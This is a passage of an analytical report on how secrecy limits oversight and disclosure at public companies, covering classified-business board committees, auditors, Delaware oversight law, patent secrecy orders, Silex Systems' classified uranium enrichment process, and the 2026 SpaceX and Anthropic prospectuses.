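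Cubic's *Classified Business Oversight Committee*, an undated charter, is looser. Cubic makes transit fare systems and military electronics, and was a listed company until 2021. Its executives could fill up to a third of the committee's seats, although the chair had to be an independent director. The charter states only that special clearances for members may be "necessary or desirable", and the committee decided how often to meet. An executive on such a committee may be overseeing their own work, but a small company may have few other people with the necessary clearances.

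The two committees also differ in what they tell the full board. Cubic's chair had to report regularly on the committee's activities. Lockheed's committee reports its actions at the next board meeting, "subject at all times to security classification level". An uncleared Lockheed director might hear that the committee had reviewed a program and was concerned about its cost, without learning what had gone wrong. The full board can revise most of the committee's decisions, but it may not know enough to tell when a revision is needed.

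Some programs are closed even to these committees, as both charters acknowledge. Lockheed promises only to request access when the committee needs it. The committee does not have to maintain continuous access, so it may have to rely on executives to tell it that a program needs attention, and those executives may have underestimated the program's cost.

### What auditors can check

Neither committee is responsible for the accuracy of the accounts. The outside auditors must check them, and like everyone else they must have a clearance and a need to know before they can see classified information. Department of Defense rules require a contractor to find that access is "essential" to tasks related to fulfilling a classified contract, and checking the accounts for shareholders does not obviously qualify. Still, Lockheed's charter provides for the committee to review classified business with the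 independent auditors where appropriate, which suggests that agencies approve some access.

A listed company can't just leave secret work out of its audit. An auditor who lacks enough evidence about a large part of the business must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and the SEC generally does not accept an audit limited in this way. Even without access to a secret program, auditors can gather a good deal of evidence by matching the government's payments to bank records, checking payroll and comparing the company's past cost estimates with the final costs.

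Estimates of future costs are much harder to check without a clearance. Suppose a contractor has spent $380 million on a secret aircraft and expects the total to be $950 million. An uncleared auditor can confirm the $380 million from invoices and pay records. To judge whether the other $570 million is realistic, the auditor would need to see test results or talk to the engineers. A cleared member of the audit team can do this, but the partner who signs the opinion may then have to accept that colleague's judgment without seeing all the evidence.

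The Pentagon's own cleared auditors examine the costs of secret contracts. Because they work for the customer, they mainly look for costs that a contractor has overstated. Understated costs are a greater risk to shareholders, especially on a fixed-price contract, where the government has less reason to check.

### The duty to oversee a company

State law governs what directors owe their company, and most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Lockheed is an exception, as is SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. But courts in other states often look to Delaware's decisions.

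The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about serious problems reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors break this duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously ignore it. Shareholders must show bad faith, which is difficult. If they succeed, the directors may have to pay damages themselves, because a company can excuse its directors from paying for carelessness but not for bad faith.

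For two decades such suits nearly always failed. That changed somewhat in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, which killed three people. The board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure for managers to report problems to it. Blue Bell argued that its managers followed government food rules, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the board itself had made no effort to monitor the company's most important risk.

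A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety. After the first crash, the directors largely accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The judge refused to dismiss the suit, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

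### Whether directors can rely on cleared colleagues

No Delaware court appears to have decided how this duty applies to classified work. A Delaware contractor might earn 30 percent of its revenue from classified programs and have ten directors, only three of whom have security clearances. The other seven would want to know whether they can leave those programs to their cleared colleagues.

Delaware law allows a board to delegate work to committees, and protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from committees and officers whom the company chose with reasonable care. Directors who may not see the classified work can therefore set up a committee, make sure it meets, and ask for any unclassified figures it can share. Blue Bell's directors did less than this to oversee food safety.

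A case about SolarWinds, a software company, also helps directors who may not see their company's classified work. Russian hackers used SolarWinds' product to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued the directors. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but the shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed it for more than two years. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that poor reporting between a committee and the board did not amount to bad faith.

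However, the law protects directors who rely on a report, and uncleared directors may receive no report about the program that matters, because the committee may lack access to the program or be forbidden to share what it knows. *Marchand* also suggests that a board cannot leave its most important risk entirely to management, which is effectively what happens when a secret program could bankrupt the company and no director has access to it.

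The problem is worst when the secret work might be illegal. Courts take *Caremark* claims most seriously when a company has broken the law, and have been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks such as cost overruns. In Nacchio's account, the NSA asked Qwest to do something he believed was illegal. If a chief executive agreed to such a request, the uncleared directors would probably be among the last to learn of it.

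Relying on cleared colleagues probably meets the legal duty in most cases. A director who asks sensible questions and accepts that secrecy law prevents a full answer is not acting in bad faith. The argument is much weaker if no director is allowed to see a program large enough to threaten the company.

A board can meet its legal duty and still oversee classified work poorly. Suppose the board is voting on a $2 billion fixed-price bid, and one of its three cleared directors has seen test results that make the price look far too low. She can vote against the bid and urge the others to do the same, but she may not tell the seven uncleared directors why. They have to decide whether to trust her or the chief executive, who may have seen the same results and drawn a different conclusion.

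The cleared directors also face more legal risk. Because they see the warnings, shareholders could accuse them of consciously ignoring a problem, while the uncleared directors can answer that they never knew. Delaware courts have held since 2023 that executives have a duty of oversight too, which includes reporting serious problems to their superiors or the board. A cleared executive should therefore report a problem to the cleared directors, if they have access to the program, and give the uncleared directors whatever unclassified warning the agency allows.

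### What shareholders can inspect

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need some credible evidence of the wrongdoing but do not have to prove it first. The Boeing shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages this way before filing their complaint, and used them to show how little the board had discussed safety.

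Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now usually get only certain formal records, including board and committee minutes, materials given to directors, and recent annual financial statements. They need a much stronger case to obtain anything else, such as emails between executives.

State law cannot give shareholders or directors access to classified information, even though directors normally have very broad inspection rights under Section 220. If an uncleared director demanded the records of a secret program, the company would have to refuse. Shareholders could ask for the unclassified minutes of a committee like Lockheed's, which might show when it met and who attended. If an agency agreed, they might also see the cost figures the committee reviewed.

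Secrecy also makes missing records harder to interpret. In *Marchand*, the minutes contained no regular discussion of food safety, and the court could reasonably infer that there had been none. If a contractor's minutes do not mention a failing secret program, the directors may have ignored it, or discussed it at length and kept the notes classified. A judge could not easily tell which, and shareholders would find it hard to show bad faith from the minutes' silence alone. An unclassified record of each meeting's date, attendance and main financial figures would help, but Cubic let its committee decide what records to keep, and Lockheed Martin's charter does not mention minutes.

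## Secrecy orders and Silex Systems, a listed company whose technology was classified

Defense contractors accept secrecy when they choose to work for the government. The US government can also impose secrecy on research that a company has paid for itself, but only when the company applies for a patent on a sensitive invention or when the research concerns nuclear weapons or the production of nuclear material. Silex Systems, a listed Australian company developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers, has been subject to the nuclear rule for 25 years.

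### How a secrecy order works

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US patent office staff screen every application for subjects that could affect national security, such as weapons, encryption and aerospace, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. They send flagged applications to the relevant defense agency, where everyone who reads one must sign a dated record. If the agency's head decides that publication would be detrimental to national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order.

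An examiner keeps assessing the application but stops once it is ready for approval. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An order expires after a year unless the agency gives notice that the national interest still requires it, which it can do every year without limit. In wartime, orders last until a year after hostilities end.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. Type 1 is the mildest and mainly prevents disclosures that would break export rules. Type 2 covers applications that contain classified technical data, which the applicant must protect like any other classified material. Type 3 is a general order for cases that fit neither description.

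An applicant can ask the patent office to lift or change an order, or to permit disclosure to particular people. The office forwards the request to the defense agency that wanted the secrecy, and that agency judges it. The office expects only about five requests a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or permit disclosure. In *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video, Hansen (2026) says that appeals stay within the government and that an inventor cannot ask a court to lift the order.

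Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, which forfeits any claim to compensation.

#### Claiming compensation

The applicant can ask the agency to pay for the damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. For example, if the agency values the loss at $4 million and the applicant values it at $10 million, the agency can pay up to $3 million at once, and the applicant can then sue for the other $7 million. A court can award the difference, although some critics describe the 75 percent limit as an automatic loss of a quarter of the invention's value.

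Proving the loss is much harder. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), an inventor said that he had lost financing, licenses and the chance to demonstrate his invention because of an order. The court accepted that the Act covered such losses, but he recovered nothing after trial because his evidence of their size was speculative. Financial Advisor explained that a secret invention has no market, so an inventor has no sales or offers from which to calculate a price. Inventors also cannot claim instead that the government has taken their property in breach of the Constitution, because a federal appeals court held in *Hornback v. United States* (1994) that the Act provides the only remedy.

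#### How many orders are in force

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, has collected the patent office's figures for years. The table uses FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, which end on September 30, and Hansen's figures for 2025.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
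|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | | | 18 |

The last column counts "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions by people and companies that are neither government employees nor contractors. From 2020 to 2024 they made up 76 of 674 new orders, or 11 percent. The government had usually helped to pay for the other inventions, so secrecy surprised their owners less. The risk to a company with no government money is very small. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,233 applications in fiscal 2025, so the 18 John Doe orders that year were about one for every 26,000 applications.

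However, the average may be a poor guide for a company in a sensitive field. FAS (2018) noted that the government has not released its current criteria for choosing inventions, so an AI developer cannot check whether its methods are covered. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and the NSA requested two.

### What an issuer under an order can tell investors

The order covers the invention and material information about it, and the Act does not expressly forbid a company from saying that it has received one. Applied Energetics, a small, publicly traded laser company in Arizona, has told investors that 11 of its patent applications are under secrecy orders. It presents the orders as an advantage because they extend the period of protection.

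An issuer can therefore probably describe the financial effects, as long as it does not describe the invention. Suppose a listed company says in February that it expects to receive a patent on a new encryption chip this year and to sell the chip abroad. In May it receives a secrecy order. If it repeats the forecast in August, it tells investors a half-truth. It could instead say that it no longer expects the patent or any foreign sales this year, and reduce its revenue forecast, without revealing to foreign governments how the chip works.

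The company would find it harder to explain the cause. Rules 171 and 0-6 would help only if an agency had also classified the invention, which is normally the case only under type 2 orders. Those made up 103 of the 356 new orders in 2024. A type 1 order permits disclosure for ordinary business purposes within the export rules, but people in any country can read a prospectus, so the company would still have to leave out the technical details.

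Young companies have a bigger problem, since venture investors usually want to inspect a technology before investing. Sierra IP Law warns that an order can bar investors, manufacturers and potential licensees from learning about the invention. The company can ask permission to show it to named people, but a defense agency would then decide who may consider investing.

According to Inventors Digest, the only way a company can escape the risk of a secrecy order is by not applying for a patent. It would then have to protect the invention as a trade secret and would have no claim against a rival who discovered the same thing independently. Many AI developers would lose little by this, because they already keep their most valuable methods secret.

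### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act makes secret all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The Act calls this restricted data. Unlike the 2009 order on ordinary classification, the Act's definition does not depend on who owns the data or paid for it. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the FAS newsletter Secrecy News, gives the example of a private citizen who sketches a weapon design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim a right to seize.

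Public interest groups criticized the idea that private work could be secret from the moment someone thought of it. In 1998 the Department of Energy responded with a regulation that lets only its secretary or deputy secretary classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing and publish a notice in the Federal Register. Shareholders of an affected company therefore learn that the government has acted, whereas they may never learn of a secrecy order.

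The first notice under the regulation, published on June 26, 2001, concerned Silex's process. Secrecy News reported at the time that the government had not used this power over private information for more than 20 years. It later called the case unique, then corrected itself after an Energy Department official recalled at least one other, which involved a different laser enrichment method.

### Silex Systems

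Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits to release energy, and most reactors need fuel with up to 5 percent. Most enrichment plants use centrifuges to separate the isotopes. The Silex process instead uses a laser tuned to excite only the molecules of uranium hexafluoride gas that contain uranium-235, which the equipment can then separate from the rest. A cheap, compact process of this kind could make reactor fuel, but it could also help a country make weapons material in a building that is hard to detect.

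Michael Goldsworthy, who still runs the company, and Horst Struve developed the process in Sydney in the 1990s. The United States Enrichment Corporation, an American fuel supplier, supported the work from 1996 to 2002, as Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* recounts. Silex had been listed on the Australian stock exchange for about three years when the Australian and American governments classified the technology. The US Energy Department called the classification "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. They had a commercial reason to cooperate, because they wanted to use the technology in the United States and the two countries had just concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement to make that possible.

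#### Licensing and raising money

Silex still found partners after its technology was classified. In 2006 it licensed the process exclusively to a General Electric business that later became Global Laser Enrichment (GLE). FAS and other arms control advocates argued that the process made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. The US nuclear regulator nevertheless granted GLE a license for a plant in North Carolina in 2012, but GLE never built the plant.

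The causes of Silex's worst years were mainly commercial, and the company could explain them to shareholders. Silex (2015) described a strategic review, a major restructuring and a very difficult year. Silex's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) warned that GE-Hitachi wanted to leave the venture, that the nuclear fuel market was depressed and that plans for a commercial plant remained uncertain. In January 2021 Silex took 51 percent of GLE, and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, took the other 49 percent.

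The market has since recovered. Silex's *Annual Report 2025* says the company sold about 33.3 million new shares to institutions that August at A$3.90 each, raising A$130 million, and smaller shareholders bought another A$19.4 million that month. Its *Appendix 4D* (2026) reported cash and deposits of A$201.7 million at the end of December 2025. These had fallen to A$180.7 million by June 2026, according to its *Appendix 4E* (2026), which also shows a yearly loss of A$38.6 million on revenue of A$21.6 million. The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave an unqualified opinion. Silex's accounts are probably easier to audit than Lockheed's because they depend less on estimates of what a secret project will cost to finish.

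#### What its reports say about classification

Silex's 2025 annual report discloses that the two governments classified the technology in June 2001. As a result, according to the report, the company may not apply for patents on its uranium process, or on similar versions of the technology for other purposes to the extent that they overlap with it. Silex is developing two such versions, one to make silicon for quantum computers and the other to make medical isotopes, so the classification can also limit how it protects products unrelated to uranium.

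Instead of patents, Silex relies on trade-secret procedures that the governments require, backed by armed guards, cameras and vetting of all staff. According to the report, a leak could reduce the value of the technology. The loss of patents may have harmed Silex less than it seems. A patent lasts about 20 years, so any from the 1990s would have expired long before GLE begins commercial operations, which it does not expect to do until around 2030. However, Silex could have applied for newer patents on improvements.

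Foreign ownership is another risk. Because GLE has no American owner, US authorities impose measures to limit its owners' influence, much as the Pentagon does with BAE Systems' American unit. The report warns that the government's interests may conflict with those of GLE or its owners, which could delay the business. Cameco has an option to raise its stake to 75 percent, but this would also need US approval.

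Investors learn much less about how well the process works. Silex's *Full Year Operational Update* (2026) says that an independent company validated a large-scale test in October 2025, confirming that the technology had reached level six of nine on a US government readiness scale. Silex identifies the validator only as "a leading Fortune 1000 technology provider". It promises much greater efficiency and throughput than centrifuges can achieve, but gives no measurements of either in the update. Outside physicists can't easily check these claims because few technical details are public. In about 2007, Laser Focus World reported doubts that the process was mature enough for practical use.

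Shareholders can still draw conclusions from what better-informed parties do. The successful test triggered a US$5 million payment from GLE to Silex. In September 2026 Cameco agreed to buy everything that GLE's planned Kentucky plant produces, according to Silex's *Global Laser Enrichment*. The US regulator is reviewing the plant and expects to finish in early 2027. Silex also reports ordinary disappointments. In August 2025 it told shareholders that GLE could bid for up to US$900 million in US funding, but a year later it reported an award of US$28.5 million.

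The Australian exchange requires companies to announce price-sensitive information immediately, except for some confidential information, including trade secrets and anything that would be illegal to disclose. The exception applies only while the information remains confidential and a reasonable person would not expect its release. Unlike Rules 171 and 0-6 in the United States, it does not require a company to publish an agency's statement, so Silex's shareholders cannot tell whether the company has ever used the exception to withhold bad test results.

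Even so, Silex's investors know more about their company's main project than Lockheed's investors know about the secret aircraft, because the governments classified the enrichment method but not the business around it. Silex's investors know the project's purpose, customer, schedule and license terms, including a royalty of at least 7 percent of GLE's enrichment revenue.

### Whether the government could classify private AI research

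Congress has not passed a law that makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. The Atomic Energy Act may apply to AI in one narrow case, where a model produces a workable nuclear weapon design. That design would seem to be restricted data, since the Act's definition covers all information about nuclear weapon design, whatever its source. The Act would not make the model's general methods secret.

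A secrecy order could cover an AI method, but only if the developer applied for a patent on it, and developers can train and sell models without patenting them. An order on one company's application also would not bind a competitor that had made the same discovery independently. The government has imposed secrecy orders on private computing research, including one in 1978 on an encryption device developed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted that order within months, after he and his university protested.

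Ordinary classification is the most likely route, because a contract can give the government the ownership or control that the 2009 order requires. If an intelligence agency pays a laboratory to train a version of its model on secret intercepts, the agency can classify that version. The original model would normally still belong to the laboratory. Ownership or control is less clear if the agency also pays for research that improves the original. The laboratory could argue that it only sold the agency a service, while the agency could argue that the research was produced for the government. Contracts can also restrict patents. *Classified Inventions*, a clause used by Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, requires a subcontractor to send the government any patent application that discloses secret work before filing it.

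An investor in a listed AI developer would therefore want to know whether government contracts fund its core research and whether those contracts let an agency block publication. The company could usually answer both questions without describing the research.

Export controls can restrict private technology without making it secret, for example by requiring a license to send software abroad or to share controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The government restricted exports of Anthropic's models in 2026. A company under such controls can normally tell shareholders about the restriction and the sales it expects to lose. AI laboratories also kept quiet in 2026 about the encryption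 weaknesses they had found, but there was no classification decision, and none of these powers explains their silence.

#### Proposals to extend the law

The best argument for a wider law is that the harm from publishing a dangerous discovery does not depend on who paid for it. A privately funded laboratory could find a way to make a biological weapon, and the 2009 order would probably not let the government classify the method. In 2024 Gladstone AI, which the State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI, recommended that the government urgently consider banning publication of the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Silex's history also shows that a private company can survive the classification of its main technology.

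But Silex has one secret process, and it can still describe and price the ordinary uranium that the process produces. A frontier AI developer's products are its models, and investors need to know what those models can do. If a law made the capabilities of advanced models secret from creation, the developer might have to omit the most important facts about its business from its prospectus. Lawmakers would also struggle to define what the law covered. Uranium enrichment is a narrow field that needs specialized equipment, whereas thousands of companies and universities around the world work on AI.

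Extending the patent system's powers to put more AI work under secrecy orders would also give developers a reason to stop applying for patents. If they stopped, the government would lose its early view of their technology. Locke, in *The Invention Secrecy Act*, describes the patent office as a funnel through which the government learns about new technologies before the public does. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on keeping economically important applications secret, but Congress did not change the law.

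#### The Progressive and free speech

A law against publishing private research would also restrict speech before it happens, which American courts call a prior restraint and rarely allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, in the leading case on privately gathered nuclear information, the government sued The Progressive, a monthly magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.

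Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had based the article on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that it still contained restricted data. In March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He thought that wrongly stopping the article would cause a serious but limited loss of free speech, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. A newspaper printed similar information while the magazine's appeal was pending. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article that November.

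The Progressive case is a weak precedent because it produced only a temporary order from one trial judge, and no appeals court ruled on it. The government could cite it to block publication of model-generated instructions for a biological weapon, for example. The government would have more difficulty using it against a paper on making models reason better, because the harm would be less direct and the research has many peaceful uses. It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that it protects computer source code, but programmers can read source code, and nobody can read weights in the same way.

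FAS considers John Doe secrecy orders constitutionally suspect for the same reason. Secrecy News wrote in 2001 that no court had tested whether the laws on private nuclear data and inventions were constitutional. Companies have had little reason to challenge these laws in court. Silex accepted classification because it needed American licenses and partners, and an AI developer that depends on government contracts might well do the same. Such contracts also weaken the free-speech objection, because courts generally enforce promises of secrecy made in exchange for access to classified information.

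## The SpaceX and Anthropic share prospectuses

In 2026 two frontier AI developers had to describe their dealings with the US government in a prospectus. SpaceX became one in February, when it absorbed xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models. It filed publicly for a share sale in May. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, or $75 billion, and the company listed on Nasdaq later in June.

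Before filing a prospectus publicly, companies can submit a draft that only SEC staff see. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had done so, and it filed publicly on October 26. OpenAI said on June 8 that it had recently submitted a confidential draft too, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI had not decided when to go public and warned that "it may be a while". Investors therefore could not compare its draft with the SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses.

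### SpaceX's government revenue

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) attributes "approximately one-fifth" of the company's 2025 revenue to US federal agencies. Total revenue was about $18.7 billion, so the agencies paid roughly $3.7 billion. The total includes xAI and the social network X, whose past results SpaceX combined with its own. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) points out that the government's share would probably be higher without those two businesses.

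The one-fifth figure combines secret and open work. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's national security launch program, and all five of NASA's cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. It also sells Starshield, a version of its Starlink internet satellites adapted for tracking targets, reconnaissance and missile warning. The prospectus describes Starshield as a network for national security customers but does not report its revenue separately.

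Investors can track SpaceX's secret launches more easily than Lockheed's secret aircraft. SpaceX books the revenue and costs for most customer payloads at launch or when the payload reaches orbit. The cargo may be classified, but anyone near the launch site can see the rocket, so investors can count the missions and roughly estimate the income.

Starshield is harder to value. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX announced more than $6 billion in multi-year government contracts for Starshield. That is well above the company's federal revenue in 2025, but "multi-year" could mean two years or ten, and investors cannot tell from a contract's value how much profit it will bring.

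### What SpaceX says about classified contracts

Two risk factors in Amendment No. 1 deal mainly with government customers, and much of their text could apply to any government contractor. Agencies can cancel contracts at will, Congress approves money a year at a time, and auditors may dispute costs. SpaceX also warns that some contracts require facilities and employees with security clearances. If it cannot get or keep enough of them, it might be excluded from some classified programs, and the government could end existing contracts. The filing also lists classified information among the things hackers might steal or the use of AI might expose.

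Northrop Grumman and Kratos warn shareholders that secrecy limits what they can say about classified programs. SpaceX's two risk factors on government work contain no such warning. No rule requires one, and nobody can infer from its absence how the programs are going. A warning would still have been useful, because SpaceX expected to sell some of the shares to individual investors, many of whom had probably never owned a defense stock.

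The warning about clearances refers to "certain of our employees". Neither that passage nor the long one on SpaceX's dependence on Musk mentions his own access to secret work, which press reports described as limited in late 2024. His access may have changed since then.

The more useful disclosures are specific to SpaceX. The company says it may launch its own payloads ahead of additional government ones, partly to put AI computers in orbit, and admits that this could limit revenue and provoke lawsuits. It also says governments may hesitate to rely on its satellites if they think it could suspend service for political reasons. Lockheed does not operate its own fleet of fighters, so it has no comparable reason to favor itself over its customers.

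According to SpaceX's prospectus, most revenue in its Space segment comes from fixed-price contracts, the kind that produced Lockheed's losses on classified work. The risk of such losses is probably smaller for rockets SpaceX has flown hundreds of times than for a new type of military satellite.

Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) found that many of the filing's unusual warnings concern Musk. One describes how Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in 2024 over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time.

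### Musk's control and the 3 percent rule

Each of SpaceX's Class B shares carries ten votes, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering. Class B holders alone elect just over half the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Because one person controls the company, Nasdaq's rules do not require it to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX does not expect to have such committees. Lockheed's committee for classified business consists entirely of independent directors, but SpaceX is not required to create a similar one.

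Shareholders who distrust the board will find it very hard to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws use a 2025 Texas law to limit such suits to shareholders or groups who own at least 3 percent of the shares. At the offering price, SpaceX was worth $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind, so 3 percent cost about $53 billion, a stake few institutions could reach alone. A federal district court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX acknowledges that others may challenge it.

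Shareholders who met the threshold would still have to overcome Texas law's presumption that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. They would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A claim that directors had merely neglected a failing secret program would probably not qualify.

The bylaws also apply the 3 percent threshold to shareholder proposals. The proposer must hold the shares for six months and solicit votes from the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. New York State's pension fund, which asked AT&T about surveillance in 2013, had $160.7 billion at the time. It would have needed to invest about a third of that in SpaceX to meet the threshold for asking the same question there.

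### Disputes without a public ruling

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge, usually in closed proceedings and with almost no right of appeal. The SEC had long discouraged companies from requiring public shareholders to arbitrate, but on September 17, 2025, it announced that mandatory arbitration clauses do not conflict with federal securities laws. According to National Law Review, SpaceX is the first major company to adopt such a clause as part of its initial public offering, and its shareholders must arbitrate claims under those laws.

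Amendment No. 1 describes a more complicated route. Shareholders must first take nearly all disputes with the company to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases that opened in 2024. If a shareholder sues in another court and that court refuses, in a final judgment, to transfer the case, the dispute goes to arbitration under the expedited rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. If the courts will not enforce the arbitration clause either, a federal court in Houston hears the case. Shareholders cannot bring a class action or have a jury in any of these places.

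Whether a claim is decided in court or in arbitration depends on the statute behind it. State courts can hear Section 11 claims over a prospectus, so the Business Court could decide those in public. Only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 act, including Rule 10b-5 suits like Khan's against Lockheed. A federal judge may well refuse to send such a case to a state court, which would trigger arbitration. National Law Review's description is therefore probably right for most suits over later quarterly reports, but less reliable for suits over the prospectus. SpaceX maintains that its clause is lawful but describes this area of law as unsettled.

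If a Rule 10b-5 claim goes to arbitration, other investors don't get a public ruling. A decision in the Lockheed case will guide every contractor that wants to reassure investors about classified programs, whereas an arbitrator's award binds only the two sides. Court files can also be one of the few public sources on secret work. For example, Nacchio's account of his meeting at NSA headquarters became public because a judge released the papers. SpaceX would probably have to mention a large arbitration in its reports, but it could keep the evidence and the arbitrator's reasoning private.

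Classified evidence might also be harder to use in arbitration. Federal judges can read it without a clearance because of their office, but private arbitrators have no such right. If the government would show a document to a judge but not to an arbitrator, an investor could lose a case that might have succeeded in court.

The ban on class actions may matter even more than the choice of forum. An investor who bought 100 shares at $135 and lost 10 percent has lost $1,350, far less than a securities case costs. A class action makes such a case affordable by combining thousands of small losses. SpaceX concedes that the extra costs of its procedures could exceed a shareholder's recovery. The bylaws also apply the 1995 statute's strict limits on pleading and document requests in arbitration. A SpaceX shareholder would therefore have the same difficulties as Khan in proving what executives knew,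 without other investors to share the cost.

Companies reasonably complain about class actions, since current shareholders largely pay for the settlements and lawyers take a large part of the money. The SEC can still sue SpaceX in open court. But the agency already has to police pure omissions in quarterly reports by itself, and SpaceX's bylaws would in practice leave it to police many half-truths alone too.

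### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation* (Nolan, 2026). One of these risks is an open conflict with the government. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

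Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts. In August a district court in California largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The September ruling did not overturn the August one, because the Washington court does not hear appeals from California. Investors who read the prospectus in October therefore had to account for two conflicting rulings.

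The filing warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan reports. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. This indirect harm probably matters more to shareholders than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Anthropic's best-known agreement with the Pentagon, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $16.8 billion for the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The agreement's full value is about 1.2 percent of that quarter's revenue. A large defense contractor that stopped using Claude to avoid trouble with the Pentagon could cost Anthropic more, especially if others followed.

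Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely warn about policy changes. Anthropic's warning is more specific than most because it describes an actual designation and pending lawsuits. Describing these events is also legally safer than presenting the harm as only a possibility.

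SpaceX's shareholders also have an interest in the dispute, because SpaceX rents spare computing capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus warns that some customers for this service depend on outside capital to pay their bills.

#### Classified uses of Claude

Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built versions of Claude for agencies that handle classified information. It could report any revenue from this work without saying what the agencies use the models for, much as Lockheed reports its losses on classified programs. Any contract term that let an agency block publication of Anthropic's research would affect the company's value far more than a few hundred million dollars of sales.

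The Pentagon dispute was easy to disclose because both sides had argued it in public. But an intelligence agency could stop using Claude on a secret network and classify that decision. If the lost business were material, Anthropic would need the agency's written statement under Rule 171 to leave it out of the prospectus. At Anthropic's present size, a single agency's business would probably not be material.

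### Export restrictions and nationalization

Press accounts of the prospectus appeared before the public could read it. On October 2, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation. The outlet tagged the article with the Commerce Department, export restrictions, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic launched in June. The public filing came more than three weeks later, so the prospectus's wording may have changed by then.

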